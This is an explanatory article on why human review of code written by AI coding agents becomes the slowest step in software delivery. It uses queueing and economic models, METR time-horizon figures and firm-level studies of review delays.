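# Human review of agent-written code: why it becomes the slowest step, and where its checks can be moved

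## What is code review, and what is it meant to do?

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of the program. Many software companies and open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and offer to improve) review code in some form, and some forbid any change that a second person has not looked at. For most of its history, both the author and the reader were human. Now AI systems called coding agents write many of the changes, but people still have to read them, and in many teams this reading has become the step that everyone waits for. Review does several different things, and whether such a team has too few readers or an outdated rule depends on what review does for it.

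### One change, from task to running software

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong delivery fee whenever a customer uses a discount code. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds the current version and every earlier one. A developer corrects the faulty calculation in a separate copy of the code and adds a small test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the shared code. Her colleagues see the changes as a list of lines removed and lines added, called a diff. Some companies, including Meta, also use "diff" to mean the whole proposal.

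Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. If her correction has broken the gift-voucher page, CI may catch it within minutes, as long as there is a test for gift vouchers. Meanwhile a reviewer, usually a colleague who knows that part of the code, reads the diff and comments on particular lines, asking, for example, why the fee is rounded there or what happens if the basket is empty. The developer replies or revises the code, and this repeats until the reviewer approves the change. She can then merge it, which means adding it to the shared code. The time from opening a pull request to merging it is its cycle time. Later the shop releases the new version to its servers, and customers pay the right fee. If the checkout fails instead, the shop has an incident (a failure that affects users or the running service),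 and the quickest remedy is often to revert (undo) the change.

A team can make approval optional or required. A human review gate is a rule that nobody can merge a change until a person has approved it. In its published account of the practice, Google describes review as one of the few processes that apply to every engineer in the company, and it requires review for almost every change, however small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) compared practices elsewhere and found that they differed. Chromium, an open-source project that Google runs, required both an approval and a successful automated build, while Microsoft's review tool let authors submit changes that nobody had approved.

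### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

Code review began as a meeting. In 1976 Michael Fagan, at IBM, described a procedure called code inspection, with stages for planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. The author and the reviewers sat in one room and went through the code line by line, looking for defects. Researchers who studied the method over the following decades mostly agreed that it found defects, but it was slow and hard to arrange. One researcher estimated that scheduling wasted a fifth of the time a traditional inspection took.

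Open-source contributors were scattered, so they needed a way to review code at a distance. Until the late 2000s, most large projects used email and similar channels. An author sent in a patch, other members criticised it when they had time, and a trusted developer added it to the code once it was good enough. Companies then built tools that kept review written and asynchronous, as it had been by email, but put the diff, the comments and the approval on one screen. These tools included Microsoft's CodeFlow, Google's Critique, Facebook's Phabricator and GitHub's pull request.

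Much of what people now say about the purpose of code review goes back to research at Microsoft and Google. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people doing reviews at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers for their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Sadowski and colleagues published a similar study of Google five years later, using 12 interviews, a survey with 44 responses, and logs of about nine million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016.

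They found that Google's review process was very light by Fagan's standard. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median time for the whole review was under four hours. In earlier research on AMD, Chrome OS and three Microsoft projects, the median time to approval was about 15 to 20 hours. More than 80 percent of Google's changes needed at most one round of corrections.

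### The jobs of a review

Programmers are most likely to say that code review is for finding bugs. At Microsoft, 44 percent of the programmers and the same share of managers ranked finding defects as the top reason for review. A second reader comes without the author's assumptions and may think of a case the author forgot, such as an empty shopping basket.

Review also keeps the design coherent, so that many people can keep changing the same code for years. A change can work and still duplicate an existing function, or solve a problem in a way that nobody else on the team uses. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed the early Google employee who introduced review there, who said the main reason was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, with finding bugs a welcome additional benefit. Google's approval rules reflect this goal. One engineer checks that the change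 is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the code agrees that it belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language approves its style. In most reviews, one person fills all three roles.

Code review is also meant to spread knowledge. If only one developer understands the billing code, the team is in trouble when she leaves, and review at least requires someone else to look at it. Bacchelli and Bird's interview guide had no question about learning, yet all but one of their interviewees brought it up. The evidence from Google is only suggestive. Developers there had seen clearly more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the rest, and those in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues read the later decline in comments as a sign that the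 teaching works. It could be, but a count of files that someone has opened measures only exposure, and people can forget a file or never take it in.

The last job is authorisation, in which a second person agrees that the change may go in. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code "secretly". Google's review tool will not accept a change until a reviewer has marked it "looks good to me". Unlike the other jobs, this one can be done by a reviewer who has barely glanced at the diff, because the rule requires only their approval.

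Code review finds fewer defects than the people doing it expect. Of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted, 165 (29 percent) proposed improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. The next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of the change. Only 78 comments (14 percent) concerned defects, of which 65 were about logic errors, mostly simple ones, and five were about security. Bacchelli and Bird warned teams against relying on review for quality assurance. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked engineers about one recent change each. All 44 who answered called review valuable in general, and two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can take over every job that review does. The paper also cites work at Microsoft by Czerwonka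 and colleagues, who concluded that the main value of review lies in maintainability and shared knowledge.

These numbers are limited because Bacchelli and Bird took their comments from 200 discussions with at least two comments each, which left out reviews that passed without discussion. The numbers also give every comment equal weight, though one about a security hole may be worth more than fifty about naming. And they miss the care that programmers take because they know a colleague will read their code. Google emphasizes this effect in its account, arguing that without review many engineers would put off writing tests and never come back to them. Review finds few bugs, but it may prevent others, and neither the Microsoft nor the Google researchers measured how many. The safer conclusion is that review reliably produces tidier code and some shared knowledge, and only occasionally catches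 deep faults.

### How much can one person read?

Every purpose of code review except simply signing off depends on the reviewer understanding the change, which takes time. This was the clearest difficulty to emerge from the Microsoft interviews. When people complained about scheduling and lack of time, Bacchelli and Bird could trace the complaints to the effort of working out what the code did and why. In the survey, 91 percent of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, chiefly deeper and more detailed. Programmers also rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding, which partly explains why reviewers so often comment on formatting instead.

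Authors do not always explain their code to reviewers. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers in which only 26 percent said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review.

A single figure for review speed in lines per hour would average over readers who own the code and readers who have never seen it. Sadowski and colleagues instead used Google's review tool logs to measure hours spent reviewing. Over five weeks from October 2016, developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on reviews, with a median of 2.6. The median reviewer handled about four changes a week. Dividing the median hours by the median number of changes gives roughly forty minutes per change. Half of all changes at Google touched 24 lines or fewer.

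That division is crude and doesn't give a reading speed, because it combines medians from different periods, the time includes second looks after a revision, and a few very long changes may account for much of it. It also describes one company a decade ago, with unusually small changes and good tools. Still, it suggests that reviewing even a modest change takes a person roughly tens of minutes. Other estimates of the time spent on review are higher. Monperrus writes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on it and cites the Google research, although the 3.2 hours a week reported there is about 8 percent of a forty-hour week. In an earlier survey, open-source developers estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week.

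Reviewers examine large changes less thoroughly. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew. In Google's data, the average number of comments per change peaked at 12.5, for changes of about 1,250 lines, which is one comment per hundred lines. Google therefore urges its developers to keep changes small.

### What a coding agent does

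Most programmers first used AI as autocomplete. The tool guessed the rest of a line or the next few lines, and the programmer accepted or rejected each guess while typing. The programmer was still the author in the ordinary sense, since they planned the code and at least glanced at every line.

A coding agent takes on the whole task. Monperrus defines it as a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) running in a loop, where it can read and write files, run commands and tests, and look up documentation until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Given the complaint about delivery fees, an agent searches the repository for the calculation, edits it, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries another correction before opening the pull request. The person who set the task need not have read any of the code.

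METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how large a task an agent can manage by its "time horizon." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success.

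OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon (the length of task a model can complete) of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In the original version, the leading models' horizon had doubled every four months.

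A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time the agent spends on them. METR notes that agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A team can't hand any two hours of its ordinary work to an agent with a two-hour horizon and expect it done, because half the attempts fail at that level of difficulty. The two hours also refer to the time a person new to the project would need, such as a fresh hire or a contractor, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real ones, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

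Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The length of the time horizons, in hours, is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

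The human review gate developed when every author worked at human speed. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes its success to a "happy accident of relative speed": an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. Google's old logs are consistent with this account, as the median developer there wrote about three changes a week and reviewed about four. Authors and reviewers were largely the same people, so every programmer the company hired added both code and review capacity. The gate depends on people being able to read code about as fast as it arrives. When only people may approve changes, a coding agent adds code to review without adding a reviewer.

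## Why does faster coding make review the slowest step?

A change passes through several steps before customers use it, and a coding agent shortens only some of them. The others take as long as before, so they make up a larger share of the total time. If the team also uses its agents to start more changes, those changes wait in line for the same reviewers. The examples below show both effects, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

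### The limit on a single change

Suppose a change takes ten working days from request to release. Coding takes four of them, and the other six are spent agreeing on what to build, then reviewing, testing and releasing it. An agent that codes ten times faster cuts the four days to 0.4, so the whole change takes 6.4 days and is finished 1.56 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the other six days would remain, so faster coding alone can't make the whole process more than 1.67 times as fast.

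This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for machines with many processors. If a step takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

total gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

The overall gain stays below 1 / (1 − *f*) however large *s* becomes, so the ceiling depends on the share of time originally spent on coding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 percent of the development cycle, which would mean a ceiling between 1.33 and 1.54. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) reports the same effect inside a large organisation, where even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest end-to-end gains.

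The law also explains how review can become the slowest step without slowing down. If review, including the wait for a reviewer, took three of the original ten days, it was 30 percent of the total and shorter than coding. It still takes three days, but that is now 47 percent of the 6.4-day total, while coding is 6 percent. Even faster coding could therefore shorten the total by at most another 6 percent.

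Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen strictly one after another and that only one gets faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to chip design, points out that real steps overlap and that agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking. The law is a good reason not to assume that faster coding makes delivery equally faster, but it doesn't limit how much AI could speed up the whole process.

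It also assumes that the team does the same amount of work as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) raises the alternative, Gustafson's law, in which people use the extra power to do more work in the same time. Some teams do. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, reports that engineers at Mergify, a company that sells merging tools, opened 1.3 pull requests each per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026. When more changes reach the same reviewers, the time each change spends in review no longer stays constant.

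### The line for review

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a line with one server:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Here the server is the team's reviewing effort, modeled as one reviewer who can review an average of ten changes a day. The time in the system includes both the wait and the review. The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Finally, it assumes that the reviewer handles one change at a time, nobody withdraws a change, and the average arrival rate stays below capacity.

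| Changes arriving per day | Average time in the system | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.6 | 2.5 days | 24 |
| 12 | no limit | grows by 2 a day |

A 20 percent increase in arrivals, from 8 to 9.6, makes the average change take five times as long. Reading it still takes only a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. A line forms even below capacity because changes arrive unevenly, and the reader can't use an idle hour on Monday to review the six changes that arrive on Tuesday. With less spare capacity, each cluster takes longer to clear, and the next one often arrives before the reader has finished.

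At 12 arrivals a day, the reader falls behind by two changes every day. After 20 working days, about 40 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait four days for its turn. After 40 working days, a new change will wait eight days.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that drops the assumption about how review times vary. The average wait is the product of three factors:

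average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

The first factor depends on *ρ*, the fraction of time the reader is busy, and rises steeply as *ρ* approaches 1. In the second, *c*² measures how widely review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The simple formula is the case where *c*² equals 1. If *c*² rises to 3, the wait doubles, even though the average review time is unchanged.

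### What lengthens the line

When changes are larger, a team can review fewer of them. If the team still receives 8 changes a day but each takes 20 percent longer to read, its capacity falls from 10 a day to 8.3, and the average time for a change to get through review rises from 0.5 to 3 days. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests by coding agents and found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of a change and the number of reviews and comments it drew. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) likewise links the number of lines and files more closely to review workload than to whether the project accepts the change. Review effort also varies widely among agents' changes. In the data that Dao and colleagues used, 28.3 percent merged within a minute,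 while others went through repeated rounds of comments or stalled.

Changes that need corrections return to the review queue. Suppose 15 percent of reviews end with a request for corrections, and a repeat review takes as long as the first. The reviewer can finish only 8.5 changes a day instead of 10. With 8 new changes arriving each day, the average change spends a total of 2 days in the queue, not counting the time its author spends on corrections. If 20 percent of reviews end with such a request, the reviewer can finish only 8 changes a day and has no slack, so the queue keeps growing.

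Some faults get past the reviewer and have to be repaired later, which takes much longer than the review. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two ways of doing a task, again with illustrative numbers. By hand, it takes a person about an hour, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking the draft, but 15 percent of drafts contain a hidden error that takes more than two further hours to fix on average. The AI route takes less human time on average, 0.85 hours instead of 1, but the time varies far more. When a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes by hand. The wait is shorter with AI only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because the team is then so busy that any saving in average time matters more than the occasional long repair.

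Changes also go out of date as they wait, because other people keep merging theirs. A merge conflict occurs when two changes alter the same lines and the software can't combine them. Two changes can also pass every test separately but fail when combined. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan et al., 2019) measured this second kind of conflict in the code for Uber's phone apps. The chance of a conflict was 5 percent with two changes under way in the same part of the code, and 40 percent with 16. A change one to ten hours behind the shared code had a 10 to 20 percent chance of breaking it.

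Agents create more opportunities for these conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4 percent of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with others. When it replayed the merging of 747 pairs, it found conflicts in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent and 41.7 percent of pairs from different agents. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests that were still open or had closed without merging, and about 28 percent conflicted. The rate was about 10 percent for changes of around two lines and 32 to 33 percent for medium-sized ones. The sample has no human comparison and leaves out everything that merged, so these figures don't show that agents cause more conflicts than people. They do suggest a loop in which a longer line of waiting pull requests produces more conflicts, and the work of fixing and often re-reviewing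 the conflicting changes lengthens the line again.

The calculations so far also underestimate review time because they assume that anyone can review any change. Danjou writes that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to review certain areas of the code. Suppose five reviewers can each handle two changes a day, and eight changes arrive each day. If any reviewer can take any change from a shared queue, a change takes about 0.8 days on average to get through review. If each reviewer is the only person who knows one fifth of the code, there are five separate queues, each with 1.6 arrivals a day, and the average rises to 2.5 days because one specialist may have a backlog while another has nothing to review. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore base the capacity in their model on the scarce senior reviewers, not the team's headcount.

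### How far can code replace people?

Economists describe this dependence on people with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Above 1, AI-written code and human effort are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, so more code is of little use without more people to check and release it. At an elasticity of 0.25, for example, a team that minimises its costs will use only 0.25 percent more code per hour of human effort when code becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to that effort. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

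Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who estimate the elasticity in software at 0.25, derive what a low value implies. If the human effort at the next step stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code raises output by a limited factor:

largest possible gain = (1 − *θ*) raised to the power *σ* / (*σ* − 1)

Here *σ* is the elasticity, and *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the supply of code rises by 1 percent. These examples use an invented value of 0.5 for *θ*. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an infinite supply of code raises it by 26 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double. With an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no upper limit.

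A low elasticity doesn't show that review in particular is the slowest step, because the human effort also includes deciding what to build and preparing releases. It also isn't inevitable, because the formula holds human effort fixed, whereas a real team can move people from writing to reviewing, and better tools could reduce the checking each change needs.

### What the model predicts for each remedy

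More reviewers would help the overloaded team described earlier, which receives 12 changes a day and can review 10, and the first few would help most. Raising capacity to 12.5 brings the average time per change down to 2 days, and raising it to 14 brings it down to half a day. The obvious people to add are the developers whose coding the agents now do. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this works for a team that does both jobs if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, and if enough tasks go to the AI. With their figures of 0.85 hours for checking and rework and 1 hour for doing the task by hand, a team with 10 percent too much work would have to give the AI at least 61 percent of its tasks, and the number of tasks could not rise. New reviewers also have to learn the code first. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, that adding people to a late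 project adds to the communication between them.

A team can instead accept fewer changes. At 8 a day, the average time falls to half a day, but the team merges only those 8 when it could have merged nearly 10. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay that argues for throttling the inflow, gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust. The work a team turns away still waits, but as an idea, so it can't conflict with anyone's code.

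Splitting changes into smaller pieces helps only if it adds little work. Suppose a team receives 8 changes a day, can review 10, and cuts every change in two. If each half takes half as long to read, the average time per piece, including waiting, falls from 0.5 to 0.25 days. If each half takes 60 percent as long as the whole, because the reader has to work out the context twice, the average rises to 1.5 days.

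Faster review has a similar drawback. The overloaded team needs to read more than 20 percent faster to keep up. At 30 percent faster, the average time is 1 day, but if rushing means that one change in ten needs a second review, the team can finish only 11.7 changes a day and the line grows again.

The last option is to let some changes merge without human review. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes the company Assembled doing this for low-risk changes. If a third of the 12 changes merge this way, 8 remain and the average time should be half a day. But the exempt changes are likely to be the easy ones. If they take half the average time to read, the other 8 fill the reader's day and the line still grows. Exempting the changes that already merge within a minute would save almost no time.

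### Where real review departs from the model

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found no relationship between a change's size and its time to merge, either in 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects or in 401,790 reviews from other platforms, although the queue model implies that size should matter. This is strong evidence against telling an author that a smaller change will merge sooner. It is weaker evidence against the queue model, because most of the time in a queue is spent waiting behind other changes. A large change therefore mainly delays those behind it, and comparing each change's size with its own delay would largely miss that effect.

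A bigger difference from the formula is that reviewers don't spend all day reviewing. The median developer in Google's old logs spent 2.6 hours a week on review, so much of the wait there was probably for a reviewer to stop other work. *The Final Bottleneck* also describes reviews sitting in queues before agents arrived. More capacity would do little to reduce that kind of delay. Changes also arrive in bursts, such as before a deadline, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

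A review backlog eventually stops growing because authors abandon their pull requests and maintainers close old ones. Reviewers can also read less carefully. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute of checking delays more work as the queue grows, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the risk of an error will let more drafts through unread. A team with too many changes to review may therefore have short waits and shallow reviews, and its cycle times alone would not reveal the overload.

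## How much of the extra code is shipped, and how long does it wait for review?

At firms that adopt coding agents, engineers open about a third more pull requests, finish about a seventh more work, and wait over 50% longer for approval. Chen and Stratton (2026) estimated these effects from the records of several hundred companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They revised the paper in November 2026, and the new figures are in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The results fit the queue model fairly well, since waiting time grew faster than the number of changes. It is harder to tell how much review contributes to the shortfall in finished work, because several other steps lie between a pull request and a customer.

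### What firms produced after adopting agents

The data come from Jellyfish, whose software lets companies track the work of their engineering teams. The November version covers 445 million events, such as code changes, task updates and calendar entries, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts them in March and a similar firm in September. If pull requests rise by 30 percent at the first firm over the summer and by 5 percent at the second, the method attributes the 25-point difference to the agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth.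 The method would mislead if firms tended to rush the purchase just as they began trying to increase output.

The paper measures finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in production. The table compares the August and November versions of the paper. The August figures on review come from an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), and deserve more caution than the others.

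| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12 percent, but their November estimate is above that. The newer data run five months longer, which brings in more recent agents, and they cover a somewhat different set of firms. When Jellyfish announced the first version of the research, with 500 companies, it reported no significant increase in features shipped. That summary is no longer reliable, but pull requests have still risen much more than finished work. Firms now open about 119 pull requests for the amount of finished work that used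 to take 100.

Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become larger, which could have concealed a gain in output. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change. Firms could also have used the gain to reduce staff instead of producing more software, but the August version found no significant change in employment. Its estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff. The estimate for engineers alone is less precise and would allow a fall of up to 13.8 percent, so output per engineer could have risen modestly.

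Older AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, had much less effect. They raised pull requests by 5 percent in the August version, too little to distinguish from chance, and Woodruff reports essentially no effect on resolved issues in November.

### Why approval takes longer

In the November version, a change waits 59.9 percent longer than before for a reviewer to start, and the active review takes 58.5 percent longer. Approval that used to take a day would now take about a day and a half.

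Firms have already tried moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp code when there is too much of it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these estimates and concluded that the typical firm puts more effort into review.

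Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent, so a 43.4 percent increase in review labour leaves only about 6 percent more for each one. If the labour estimate reflects hours worked, reviewers can't be spending anything close to 58 percent more time on each pull request, and most of the extra delay is waiting, including waits between rounds of comments. Reviewers do write more comments per change, which suggests some added scrutiny.

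The extra work could come from the number of changes or from their quality. Pipeline Mag considers quality the more likely cause, because in the August data pull requests had not grown in size, while the share that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13 to 25 percent. But if each returned change needs one further round of review, the number of changes accounts for more of the extra work. Before adoption, 100 pull requests would take 113 rounds. The 123 pull requests after adoption would take 139 rounds at the old return rate and 154 at the new one. The increase in pull requests therefore explains 26 of the 41 extra rounds, and the higher return rate explains the other 15.

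Reviewers may also be sending more back because the rules have changed. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages at work, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. On that engineer's project, only one senior person could approve anything, and that person reviewed the work about once a week. Better drafts would shorten the wait only by avoiding a second review. This is one case from 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. But if a company tightens its rules while adopting agents, its data will look like data from a company whose agents write worse code.

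People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. This makes the separate queues of specialists described earlier look realistic, and it limits how much hiring can help. But other people might also have been able to do those reviews, and teams may simply prefer to ask whoever will understand the change fastest. By November, 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted an AI review tool, but people still did most of the reviewing.

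Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, though the estimate was a slight fall. Woodruff interprets this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults before they ship. It could also mean that agents' code is no worse and reviewers are raising minor objections to it. Woodruff also notes that bug reports are a very different measure from outages, and that companies which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

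### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied individual developers instead of firms. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with Microsoft's records of who used GitHub's AI tools. They matched each developer who started using a tool with one who never did and who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Going back a year reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI without the researchers knowing.

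The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches ("supervised" in the table), and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. The table gives the percentage change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. The last column adds up the three effects, because developers usually keep the older tools when they take up newer ones.

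| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | +30% |

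Autonomous agents could not publish a release themselves, so the last row has no figure for them. The 20 percent figure for supervised agents combines products with very different results. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29 percent more releases. The estimates were 1.3 percent for GitHub's own supervised agent and 0.2 percent for OpenAI's Codex, neither distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code's early users may have been more skilled to begin with.

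Developers tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool appear to increase output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits. People who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed an increase of about 23 percent, well below the 109 percent for supervised agents.

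The figure for lines of code is much larger than the 44 percent that Chen and Stratton found, partly because the two teams calculated their averages differently. Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who wrote little before adoption. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, although together they produce only 11 percent more. Chen and Stratton counted a whole firm as having adopted agents even if many of its engineers hardly used them, which lowers their estimates.

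The release figures cover a narrower group, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for people who had published something in the weeks before adoption, roughly one in eight of those who took up agents. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active. If the release figures mostly cover busier developers, some of the drop in gains between commits and releases would come from comparing different people. That can't explain all of the drop, because Demirer and colleagues found the same decline from stage to stage among developers at all levels of activity.

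### What the elasticity of 0.25 measures

Demirer and colleagues got their elasticity by fitting a model to the autocomplete column alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through all the stages before it. They looked for the two numbers that best reproduced the decline, and found an elasticity of 0.25 and a value of 0.75 for *θ* from the earlier formula, applied to every stage alike. With those values, if one stage multiplies its output by *A*, the next multiplies its own by

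1 / ∛(0.25 + 0.75 / *A*³)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula repeatedly gives increases of 55 percent in files (51 percent measured), 30 percent in commits (36), 19 percent in pull requests (11), 13 percent in projects (14) and 9 percent in releases (10). The fit is good for a model with two adjustable numbers. Under the formula, even unlimited lines of code would increase the number of files by no more than 59 percent.

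Most of that loss comes between lines and files, before anyone opens a pull request, so the 0.25 does not measure review. The model also underpredicts the gains from newer tools. From the extra lines that supervised agents produce alone, it predicts about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests, presumably because these agents also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its numbers suggestive.

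Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests when developers opened them, so their counts don't separate review from everything else that happens between opening a pull request and releasing the software. The number of projects is a questionable measure of what happens in between, because a developer can do twice as much work on the same project without raising it, even though none of that work is lost. Similarly, a team that releases once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release without raising the release count. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, names human bottlenecks as "the culprit". Demirer and colleagues' results broadly support that, but they don't show that reviewers in particular are the bottleneck.

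Demirer and colleagues also found that the total number of pull requests merged on public GitHub rose above its earlier trend in early 2025, by more than the number of new projects did. Some of these pull requests came from people who can merge their own changes without anyone's approval, so the total is a better measure of how much code there is than of how quickly reviewers approve it.

### What engineers say holds them up

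*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in that answer. Half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools. Review had slowed according to 38 percent, while 25 percent said it had become faster.

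The survey's results point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's, which makes the survey more believable than its sponsorship would suggest. It also shows that slower review is far from universal. However, respondents may not be judging from records, since 24 percent said their organisations track no review metrics. Impressions and logs seem to differ on the size of pull requests. Two thirds of respondents said their pull requests had grown, but in Chen and Stratton's November figures, lines of code rose only about 6 percent more than the number of pull requests. Jellyfish had earlier found 18 percent more code in pull requests written with AI help, so growth in those may be hard to see in an average over all changes.

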